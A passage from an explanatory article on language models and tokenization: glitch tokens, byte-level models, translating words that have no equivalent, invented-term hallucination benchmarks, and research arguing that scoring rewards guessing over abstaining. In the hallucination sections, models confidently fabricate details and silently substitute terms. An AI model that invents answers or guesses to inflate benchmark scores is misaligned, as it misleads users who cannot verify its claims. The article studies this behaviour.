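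Zhang and colleagues estimate that Qwen3.8 saw a typical fallback byte about 700 million times, if its training text was as large as its predecessor's. But the same byte appears in many different characters, much as "e" appears in many English words, so seeing it often teaches the model very little about any particular Amharic word. The model needs Amharic text to learn that.

Splitting words into small pieces also produces more tokens, which makes text slower and more expensive to process. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu can easily need three to five times as many tokens as English. The problem can be partly fixed without enlarging the vocabulary. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, replaced some entries in two tokenizers with Ukrainian ones, which cut the number of tokens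 in Ukrainian text by 33.5% and 36.6% and changed the number in English text by at most 0.05%. Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the text better.

### Entries that the model never learned

A string can also have its own vocabulary entry even though the model has learned almost nothing about it. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noticed strange entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it answered "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. An older version of GPT-3 replied "You are a banana" to one such string. Its other replies included insults, unrelated words spelled out, and claims that it could not hear the question.

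These *glitch tokens* exist because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often from different text. Readers of the original post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several to a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. The most active members had posted tens of thousands of times. Their usernames were probably common enough in the tokenizer's text to get their own tokens, and OpenAI probably then filtered such comments out of the text it used to train the model.

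BPE can also create unused entries even when the text doesn't change. After the ten merges above, the training words are split as scroll, roll, doom, k · ing and w · ing. Six of the ten new entries (ro, rol, in, do, doo and sc) no longer occur in these words. They were only steps toward longer entries, but they stay in the vocabulary.

The way training works explains why such an entry stays meaningless. In its simplest form, each training step changes a token's embedding **e** according to

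**e** ← (1 − ηλ)**e** − η**g**

where η is the size of the step and **g** is the gradient, which shows how changing **e** would affect the model's error. λ is the strength of *weight decay*, a common technique that pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero. If the token doesn't occur in the text for that step, its embedding can't affect the error, so **g** is zero. Without weight decay, the embedding of a token that never occurs keeps the random numbers it started with. With weight decay, it shrinks towards zero. Either way, the later layers receive numbers that they never learned to use. GPT-2 is an exception, because it uses the same table of numbers for reading tokens and for predicting them. Training keeps teaching it not to predict the unused tokens, and this moves their embeddings too.

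### Finding glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by asking GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 entries in its vocabulary, then checking the failures with ChatGPT. They classed 133 of the remaining 374 tokens as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments that the model completed, for example by repeating "ysics" as "physics".

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed that a program can find candidate undertrained tokens from the embeddings alone, since an untrained embedding stays near its starting size or shrinks. Zhang and colleagues used the same signal on Qwen3.8-27B. Its embedding table contains 243 spare rows that no text can select, with a typical length of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Thirteen of the 256 bytes can't occur in valid text, and exactly those thirteen were still at their starting values. The method is less precise for tokens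 with some training, because the relation between length and frequency differs from model to model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises other programs, which look for clusters of suspicious embeddings, unusual attention patterns or tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what comes next.

Estimates of the number of glitch tokens depend heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, glitch tokens make up 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 19.5% of the vocabulary of the older Mistral-7B. But between 15% and 29% of the tokens they flagged failed only the character count, which a model can get wrong even for a word it understands.

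The failures do affect meaning, however. Five models correctly answered 43.7% of questions about things named by glitch tokens. When Tang and colleagues split the names into other tokens, the figure rose to 69.3%, so "fortawesome" is not an isolated case. Deleting glitch tokens from the vocabulary doesn't work, because the tokenizer may need them to build normal tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it forms the glitch token "Rastructure" as a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure".

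Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 among the current models with glitch tokens, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different behavior that involves only ordinary words. A user types "see the below" followed by a dash, and the model writes an unrelated text. The post's author suspects that the model treats the prompt as an unfinished document and continues it.

### Models without a fixed vocabulary

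A model that reads only bytes has no unused vocabulary entries except the thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. Its input sequences are longer, though, because a typical token covers about four bytes and the model has to process each byte separately.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and token models of the same sizes. On a test of spelling and manipulating words, the largest byte model scored 99.9% and the largest token model 80.8%. The smallest byte model, with a fifteenth as many weights, still scored 99.2%. The byte models also predicted text better than token models of the same size, but the token models did better given equal compute.

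They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average information needed to encode each byte of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure isn't neutral between tokenizers. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability scores

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size).

For a byte model this is 1 × 8 = 8. For the token models of Wang and colleagues, with 49,152 entries and about four bytes per token, it is roughly ¼ × 15.6 = 3.9. Lower is better, so this bias favors the token models and can't explain the byte models' lead at equal size. A lower score may still be a weak indicator of usefulness. Among 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the differences in results on each of four standard tests.

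The byte models also seem to group bytes into larger pieces. When one copied a string of English words with the spaces removed, its attention in the middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words, which suggests that it had detected where they were.

Other designs build this grouping in. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, group bytes into patches by how hard the next byte is to predict, so that the model does less computation on predictable text. Their models matched token-based ones at sizes up to 8 billion weights. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) has the model learn where to put the boundaries along with everything else. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026), learned boundaries improved prediction but often only equalled ordinary BPE at labelling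 parts of speech and names, and the models that learned them ran about ten times slower than standard ones.

Developers can also convert an existing model to read bytes. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary to 384 entries and continued its training on bytes. The converted model had some new faults, such as getting stuck repeating itself and producing byte sequences that don't form valid characters.

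Any of these systems can take in any string, which the models of 2014 could not. Tangkhul, a language of north-eastern India, illustrates the limits of this ability. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) notes that the training text of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, contains no Tangkhul, and that the byte-level model ByT5 can process text in any script without preparation. But a model that has only the bytes of a Tangkhul sentence can copy it without understanding it. "Doomscrolling" is easier because its pieces are familiar, but a model can't tell from "doom", "scroll" and "ing" that the activity involves a phone and bad news. It has to get that from its training text, from the surrounding passage or from an embedding that someone trains for the word.

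## How do language models translate words that have no equivalent?

A modern tokenizer lets a model read a word in any language, but the model may have to translate it into a language that has no equivalent. A human translator chooses among loan words, paraphrases, explanations and the other strategies described earlier. A model has the same options, but it usually outputs a single fluent sentence that doesn't show a choice was made.

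### Errors with family words

In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) also used their kinship database to test machine translation. In December 2021, they gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me". The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations all meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me", and the Korean one also implied that the speaker was a man. Only the Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a word for "brother" that doesn't specify relative age. Unlike "My brother called", the test sentence states that the brother is younger, so the system didn't need to guess.

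They then translated 50 English sentences into the same five languages and measured each error in steps through a hierarchy of family relationships. "Elder brother" and "younger brother" are two steps apart, because the path goes up to "brother" and down again. In Korean, the average error was 1.58 steps for sentences with a lexical gap and 0.90 for all sentences. The other four languages showed the same pattern, but each had only 6 to 19 gaps, too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

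Khishigsuren and colleagues suggest using a more general word where one exists, such as Hungarian *testvér*, "sibling". Mongolian has no word for "sibling" either, so a system has to work out the brother's age from context.

Newer models still make mistakes with family words, even when the prompt describes the relative exactly. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, had five open models write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean to relatives such as "father's elder brother". GLM-5.1 did best, using a correct word 72% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst, at 24%. About half of the failed messages contained a different family word, as when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B addressed a maternal grandmother in Hindi as a paternal one.

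Some of the other failures were unrelated to meaning. The scoring program searched for listed words written in the right script, but Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters.

The models could often pick the right word from a list even when they failed to write it themselves. GPT-OSS-120B was right 91% of the time when choosing from four words, compared with 36% when writing the message. However, the wrong options were not chosen to be close in meaning, so a model could pass the multiple-choice test without distinguishing between similar words. On Hindi pairs that differ only in the side of the family, GPT-OSS-120B scored 90 percentage points higher for the father's side than for the mother's. That looks more like a tendency to use one word for both than a missing concept, since the prompt spells out the relationship.

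### Which strategies models choose

In *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate 2,600 Spanish and Japanese sentences into English, once without special instructions and once with each of six strategies. One sentence contained *sobremesa*, the Spanish word for the time people spend talking at the table after a meal.

| Strategy | GPT-4o's translation |
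|---|---|
| No instruction | They enjoyed a long after-dinner conversation. |
| Loan word | They enjoyed a long sobremesa. |
| Added explanation | The loan word, followed by a note on the Spanish custom |
| Calque | They enjoyed a long over-table. |
| Paraphrase | They enjoyed a long meal discussion. |
| Adaptation | They enjoyed a long after-dinner chat. |
| Several options | They enjoyed a long after-dinner conversation/afternoon/meal time. |

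Bilingual judges ranked the seven versions of each sentence in a sample. On average they liked the added explanation best and the bare loan word least, often because it made the translation feel unfinished or wrong. Listing several options worked best for words that are more specific in one language than in the other. Explanations became more popular when the judges imagined the translation was for a textbook, and less popular when they imagined it was for a film. Unlike most people who need a translation, these judges could read the original, so they knew what each version left out.

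Two studies of what models do by default seem to have conflicting findings. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight models, mostly from 2025, translate 500 passages of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese. All eight tended to adapt the text to Japanese habits by substituting a Japanese idiom or using a more general phrase. Models that reason step by step before answering did this more than the others.

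In one passage of the novel, a character calls someone a "hot bun", meaning a person everybody wants. The human translator kept the image of the bun and added the meaning in brackets. None of the eight models kept the image. GPT-4.1 used a Japanese idiom for someone in great demand, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote "popular person". Adapting a phrase can also change its meaning. The novel has a proverb that even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice, which Gemini 2.5 Flash turned into a remark about needing capital to do business. Human raters gave the published translation 4.27 out of 5 and the highest-rated model 3.89.

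*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's default translations of passages from novels, in 12 language directions, with its translations under two instructions. One instruction was to preserve the meaning and add nothing, and the other was to write what would sound natural to the new readers. The default translations were closer to those written under the first instruction.

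The difference may come partly from the definitions. Wang and Di count a general phrase like "popular person" as adapting to Japanese, but the phrase also preserves the core meaning and adds nothing. The studies also used different languages and texts. Explanations seem to be rare across the results. In Wang and Di's study, mixed strategies, such as a literal translation with a note, made up less than a fifth of the output, although Bremerman and colleagues found that readers prefer explanations.

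Suchdev and Lovato (2026), cited in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), found that when models substitute something local, the substitute differs between model families. Yuan and colleagues also report that models often translate cultural items badly despite having learned what they mean. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B could pick out family words that it failed to write.

### Finding gaps from embeddings

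In the tests so far, people had to identify the gaps. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether a program could find them from a model's internal activity. They used emotion adjectives from a dataset that marks which words have a single-word translation. They compared 19 Korean and 27 English *gap words*, which have no such translation, with 209 Korean and 235 English words that do.

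They placed each adjective in the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and took its embedding from one of five small models trained only on Korean and English. They then looked for the word's nearest neighbour in the other language. The usual measure of nearness is the *cosine*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some words are close to almost everything, so Jung and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

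score(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r*(*x*) is the average cosine between *x* and its ten nearest words in the other language, and *r*(*y*) is the same for *y*. Suppose a Korean word for "happy" has a cosine of 0.80 with "happy", and the two averages are 0.60 and 0.62. The pair's score is 1.60 − 1.22 = 0.38. A gap word might have a cosine of 0.72 with its nearest English word and averages of 0.64 and 0.66, for a score of 1.44 − 1.30 = 0.14. The gap word is fairly close to many English words but not especially close to any one of them.

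Jung and colleagues calculated these scores in 4,000 embedding spaces for each language. They combined ten choices of model and layer, four ways of transforming the embeddings, and 100 random divisions of the ordinary words into training and test sets. Gap words tended to have lower scores in 94% of the spaces for Korean words and 97% of those for English words.

The 94% and 97% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Jung and colleagues measured the difference with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary word scores higher than a randomly chosen gap word. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the percentages count every space above 0.5, even those only slightly above it. The 4,000 spaces also reuse the same few models and gap words, so their results aren't independent.

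A classifier that combined scores from several spaces reached an AUC of 0.81 for Korean words and 0.76 for English words. It flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. Given the AUCs, it must also have flagged at least 30 ordinary Korean words and 49 ordinary English words, so more than six in ten of the flagged words were false alarms. The method can shorten the list a bilingual expert has to check, but it can't replace the expert.

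The classifier missed the Korean *gigomanjanghada*, which can mean "be enraged" or "be in one's glory". Only one meaning lacks an English word, and a single short sentence can't show which is intended. The classifier also missed "lovesick", possibly because the embeddings capture compound words poorly.

A low score means that no single word in the other language has a similar embedding. The model may still represent the Korean word's meaning well and be able to describe it in an English phrase, but the test would not detect this because it compared words only with other words. The result is therefore evidence about lexical gaps, not conceptual gaps. The signal also may not come from a deep level of meaning, since the best single space for English words used the first layer of a small model, where context has had little effect.

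Even words with a dictionary translation can differ from it in meaning, as "cheese" does from Russian *syr*. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) compared how Koreans and English speakers applied emotion words to music. The two words for "sad" correlated at 0.73, but those for "passionate" correlated at only 0.05. Dividing words into those with and without an equivalent misses many such partial mismatches.

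### Effects on answers and replies

Lexical gaps can also affect question answering. Jung and colleagues summarise experiments by Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024) with questions involving lexical gaps in English. Models gave worse answers when these questions were machine-translated into Catalan, German, Farsi, Hindi and Vietnamese than when the translations were ideal. Models also did worse when they worked directly in those languages than when they received an ideal English translation. Both effects were larger for languages less similar to English. The second comparison involves no translation errors, but the models may simply have been weaker in the other languages.

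*Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models from 2024 or earlier on two Korean emotion words with no direct English equivalent. *Jeong* is a bond that grows through shared experience and mutual care, and *han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing. The researchers wrote 40 dialogues for each word and had the models choose the emotion in each dialogue from a list of 34.

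When the list gave only the words, the models almost never chose correctly. Korean dictionary definitions helped most, but accuracy peaked at 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. Lee and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't supply the deep cultural understanding these words require. But the task was hard in general. The models averaged only 33% on Korean dialogues about the other 32 emotions, and many of those dialogues had more than one acceptable answer. The dictionary also defines *jeong* partly as a feeling of love or affinity, which could easily fit other kinds of affection.

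Four Korean speakers also rated the models' replies to dialogues from the whole Korean benchmark, not just those about *jeong* and *han*. For cultural appropriateness, they gave EXAONE, a Korean model, 3.71 out of 5. Llama 3.1, which is about the same size, got 2.94, and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.64. Lee and colleagues attribute EXAONE's lead over similar-sized models to its Korean training text. But the rating also covered grammar, so EXAONE may have scored higher partly because it wrote better Korean. EXAONE was no better than Llama 3.1 at naming the emotions in Korean dialogues.

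### Do models translate through English?

Some of these errors may occur because models convert other languages into English internally. English dominates the training text of many models, and *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that models overuse English-like vocabulary and grammar when writing in other languages.

Much of the evidence from inside the models comes from the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activity into token probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) applied it to Llama 2 and found that the middle layers gave the English word a higher probability than the correct word in the other language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also found a largely English-centred pattern, though it varied between models and did not always hold for grammatical words.

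Which languages a model uses internally seems to depend on its training text. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that when the input was Chinese, English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, while the multilingual model BLOOM showed a wider mix of languages. Models trained on a balanced mix of languages rely on those languages, according to research cited in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026).

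Other experiments suggest that models represent concepts separately from languages. Dumas and colleagues (2025) copied a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), the model determined the output language in earlier layers than the concept, and the researchers could change either one without changing the other. These results would be hard to explain if the model stored the concept as an English word.

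These findings are compatible if languages share a set of concepts that English has influenced more than the rest. Wendler and colleagues favour a version of this view in which English is a pivot for meanings rather than words. *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that other languages can also influence English concepts. Researchers trained models on English plus a second language, aligned them using 3,000 common English words, and compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell on contrasts such as red versus white. The positions varied with the second language. "Wedding dress", for instance, might lie nearer to red in one model and nearer to white in another.

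The theories make different predictions about words with no English equivalent. Suppose a model translates Korean *hyeong*, a man's elder brother, into Japanese, which also has a word for an elder brother. If the model passed on only the English word "brother", it would lose his relative age and have to guess which Japanese word to use. If it used concepts shared by all languages, it could keep "elder" and choose the right word. If its concepts were influenced by English, it could still keep "elder", since English has that idea, but it might pull *jeong* towards "affection".

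The logit lens can't settle this, because it shows only tokens from the model's vocabulary. A reading of "brother" would look the same whether or not the layer also represented "elder". Translation between two languages that share a distinction English lacks would be a better test. Researchers would also have to compare words that are about equally common in the training text, since a model may handle *jeong* badly only because the word is rare there.

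## What do models say about things they know little or nothing about?

Millions of people use the word *jeong*, but many terms in medicine, law and science appear only a few times on the web, so a language model has had little chance to learn them. People often ask about such terms because they don't know them, which makes it hard for them to judge the answer.

Real terms are awkward to test with because marking the answers takes an expert in each field. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing the terms. Because the things these terms name don't exist, any information a model gives about them is made up.

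### Responses to an unknown name

Jung and Gonen made up an event called the "Delta Air train crash". When a prompt asked where it took place, Google's Gemma 3-12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Researchers call this kind of fluent, unfounded answer a *hallucination*.

A model asked about an unfamiliar term can also answer about a different one. Jung and Gonen give the example of "deathinducing excitation", an invented term that a model may replace with the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins that triggers the death of a cell. If the model announces the switch ("you might be referring to..."), the user can object. A *silent substitution*, in which the model doesn't mention the switch, may be harder to notice than an invented answer because everything in it can be true. Translators create the same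 problem when they replace a term with a more general word or a cultural substitute.

Other responses show some doubt. The model may break the name into parts and guess the meaning from those. It may ask for more context, or it may *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. It may also evade the question by replying that the thing has no particular date or place of origin, which still treats the thing as real.

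### Inventing 62,411 things

Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real names. To invent a technical term, their program spliced two words and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To invent an event, a place or a creative work, the program joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, such as "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" for the name of a conference.

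This produced 109,573 candidates. The program then searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents containing more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and removed the 31,001 that appeared there. After Jung and Gonen limited how often any pattern could recur, 36,901 terms and 25,510 named entities remained.

Their main measure is

hallucination rate = responses that are not abstentions ÷ all responses.

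Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. The definition of abstention is broad and covers plain admissions of ignorance as well as requests for context, openly announced substitutions and guesses from the parts of a name.

### The wording of the question

Across six small open models, the average rate was 16.2% when the question was whether the thing exists and 33.4% when the question was what it means. One model pulls both averages up. Gemma 3-12B had a rate of 73.3% over all questions, against 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B, and without Gemma 3 the two averages fall to 10.2% and 22.8%. The gap between the questions remains, and it is wider in some of the other models that Jung and Gonen tried on a sample of 1,060 terms:

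| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3-14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

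OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never said an invented term was real when asked whether it existed, but it explained the term more than half the time when asked what it meant. So the model has some information about whether a term is real, but a question that assumes the term is real seems to stop the model from using it. A simpler explanation is that models lean towards answering "no" to any question like "Is X a real term?". That could account for part of the gap, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

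The newer Gemini model in the table did worse than the older one on every question. Newer, larger or more specialised models are not reliably better here:

- **Size.** Within the Qwen 3 family the rate mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3-70B also did worse than Llama 3.1-8B on most questions, though the two differ in version as well as size.
- **Reasoning.** Models that reason step by step before answering mostly had high rates. Jung and Gonen compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so training differences could be responsible. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate for meanings fell from 55% at low effort to 41% at medium. But at medium effort it ran out of room before answering a fifth of those questions, and the rate leaves these out.
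- **Specialist training.** MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had a rate of 47% on invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model. BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal one (90% against 64%).

Models also made things up about an invented name more often the more closely it resembled its real source, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

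### Inventions that the rate misses

A model that abstains from answering can still give false information. Mistral 7B answered that the Delta Air train crash was "not a widely known aviation incident", then described a collision with a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found specific factual claims in 23 of them. Of those 23, 11 contained something false, which is 17% of all 64. The sample is small, but users may well trust a model's next sentence more after it admits ignorance.

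Silent substitutions are harder to count, and nobody has a good estimate of how common they are. Jung and Gonen found 3,656 made-up answers that never repeated the name in the question. In half of them, the model had used a close variant, such as "constant flow element" for "constantflow element". Most of these variants were also absent from Dolma, but 327 answers used one that does occur there. In a sample of those answers covering 50 concepts, the researchers judged that the variant meant the same thing in 25 cases and something different in 20. The search only caught variants with nearly the same spelling, so it would miss a substitution like the death-inducing signaling complex.

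Some of the invented things may also exist. Dolma's data ends in 2023, and a web search on the sample flagged 4.6% of the names as real, though removing them barely changed the results. The choice of models is a more serious limit. Most are small, and none was among the strongest by late 2026.

### Invented things and rare things

Few people will ask a chatbot about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so the benchmark matters more if models treat these the way they treat real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen therefore compared the two. They called a real concept rare if it occurred at most 15 times in Dolma, and common if it occurred at least 500 times. For each of eight models and four questions, they calculated how often the model abstained, separately for terms and entities, which gave 64 pairs of rates.

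The correlation between abstention rates on invented and rare concepts was 0.777, so one rate accounts for about 60% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Between invented and common concepts, the correlation was 0.306, or about 9% of the variation. Generally cautious models abstain on everything, which would produce some correlation, but it would do so for common concepts too. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, mostly by expressing doubt or offering alternatives. With common concepts, they more often assumed the thing existed and declined only to give the particular detail.

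The result covers only whether models answer, not whether their answers are correct. A confident answer about a rare disease may be right, but one about an invented term is always wrong. Still, the result suggests that these models often fail to tell apart a name they have barely seen and one that nobody has ever used.

### Frequency and the long tail

Most facts appear in very few documents, and researchers call these rarely mentioned facts the *long tail*. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how rarity affects accuracy by counting, for each of many trivia questions, the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, got about 25% right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around ten thousand, or roughly ten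 percentage points more for every tenfold increase. To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers removed relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, which did worse on the affected questions.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They studied 34 models that recognise or generate images and counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. Much of these models' success on new tests seems to have come from the concepts appearing in their training data, though many people had taken it as evidence that the models could generalise to unfamiliar concepts.

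Kandpal and colleagues estimated that language models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts. Jung and Gonen cite 2026 research by Gekhman and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning helped models retrieve facts they had stored but did not otherwise produce. Some failures on rare facts are therefore failures of recall, and more training text is not the only way to fix them.

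The strongest models have also become much better at obscure questions. In November 2025, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, after the firm had removed the easiest questions, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly. This doesn't show that frequency has stopped mattering, because the benchmark doesn't sort its questions by how often the answer occurs in training text, and the leading companies keep that text private.

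### How often the leading models guess

AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and the model has to write the answer instead of choosing from a list, as the Artificial Analysis methodology describes. Its "hallucination rate" differs from the one in PhantomBench. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

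The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. It varies widely among the leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

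A rate of 59% does not mean that most of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
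| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so its 59% means it answered between an eighth and a fifth of all questions incorrectly.

A low rate can also mean very little, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Argon's result is more impressive because it keeps its rate down while answering nearly half of the questions correctly.

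Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and a few hours later as 2%. Artificial Analysis put it at 50%. These figures can't be measurements of the same thing, and how far a reader trusts the model could depend heavily on which one they see.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

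*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation. The first part concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't seen it has to guess. The share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that don't occur at all, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

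The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and abstaining scores none, so guessing is always the better strategy. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, illustrated this with two of its own models. The older o4-mini got 24% of a set of factual questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy alone.

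Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. AA-Omniscience's net score is the special case where *t* is 50% and a wrong answer costs one point.

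Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Conversation* that the remedy could ruin a consumer product. Xing argued that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, many people would switch to something that always answers. Estimating confidence well also takes extra computation, which may be justified in medicine but not in casual chat. Xing's objection is to the remedy more than the diagnosis, and it suggests that customers reward guessing too, in which case better benchmarks would fix only part of the incentive.

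The proposal also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of *p*. Penalties can teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but they help much less if it is equally confident about a real disease and an invented one. Models do have some internal signals of unfamiliarity, though how reliable these are is a separate question.

The evidence since 2025 fits the incentive account fairly well but doesn't prove it. Jung and Gonen cite the AbstentionBench benchmark, on which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, as expected if the training rewards right final answers and gives nothing for admitting ignorance. The account could also explain why models accept a false premise so easily, since test questions almost always concern things that exist. Google's recent models show that the habit can change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original AA-Omniscience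 in late 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 points for the next version, and Argon is at 4%, though on revised questions. Google hasn't explained how it did this, so better incentives are only one possible explanation.

Changing the scoring still leaves a choice about how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon then gets 10 × 0.58 + 5 × 0.89, or about 10.3 of the 15 points. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 10.1, although its net score is 13 points higher. Fable might suit someone who wants a lead to check, but a person who can't check anything might prefer Carbon.

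### What web search changes

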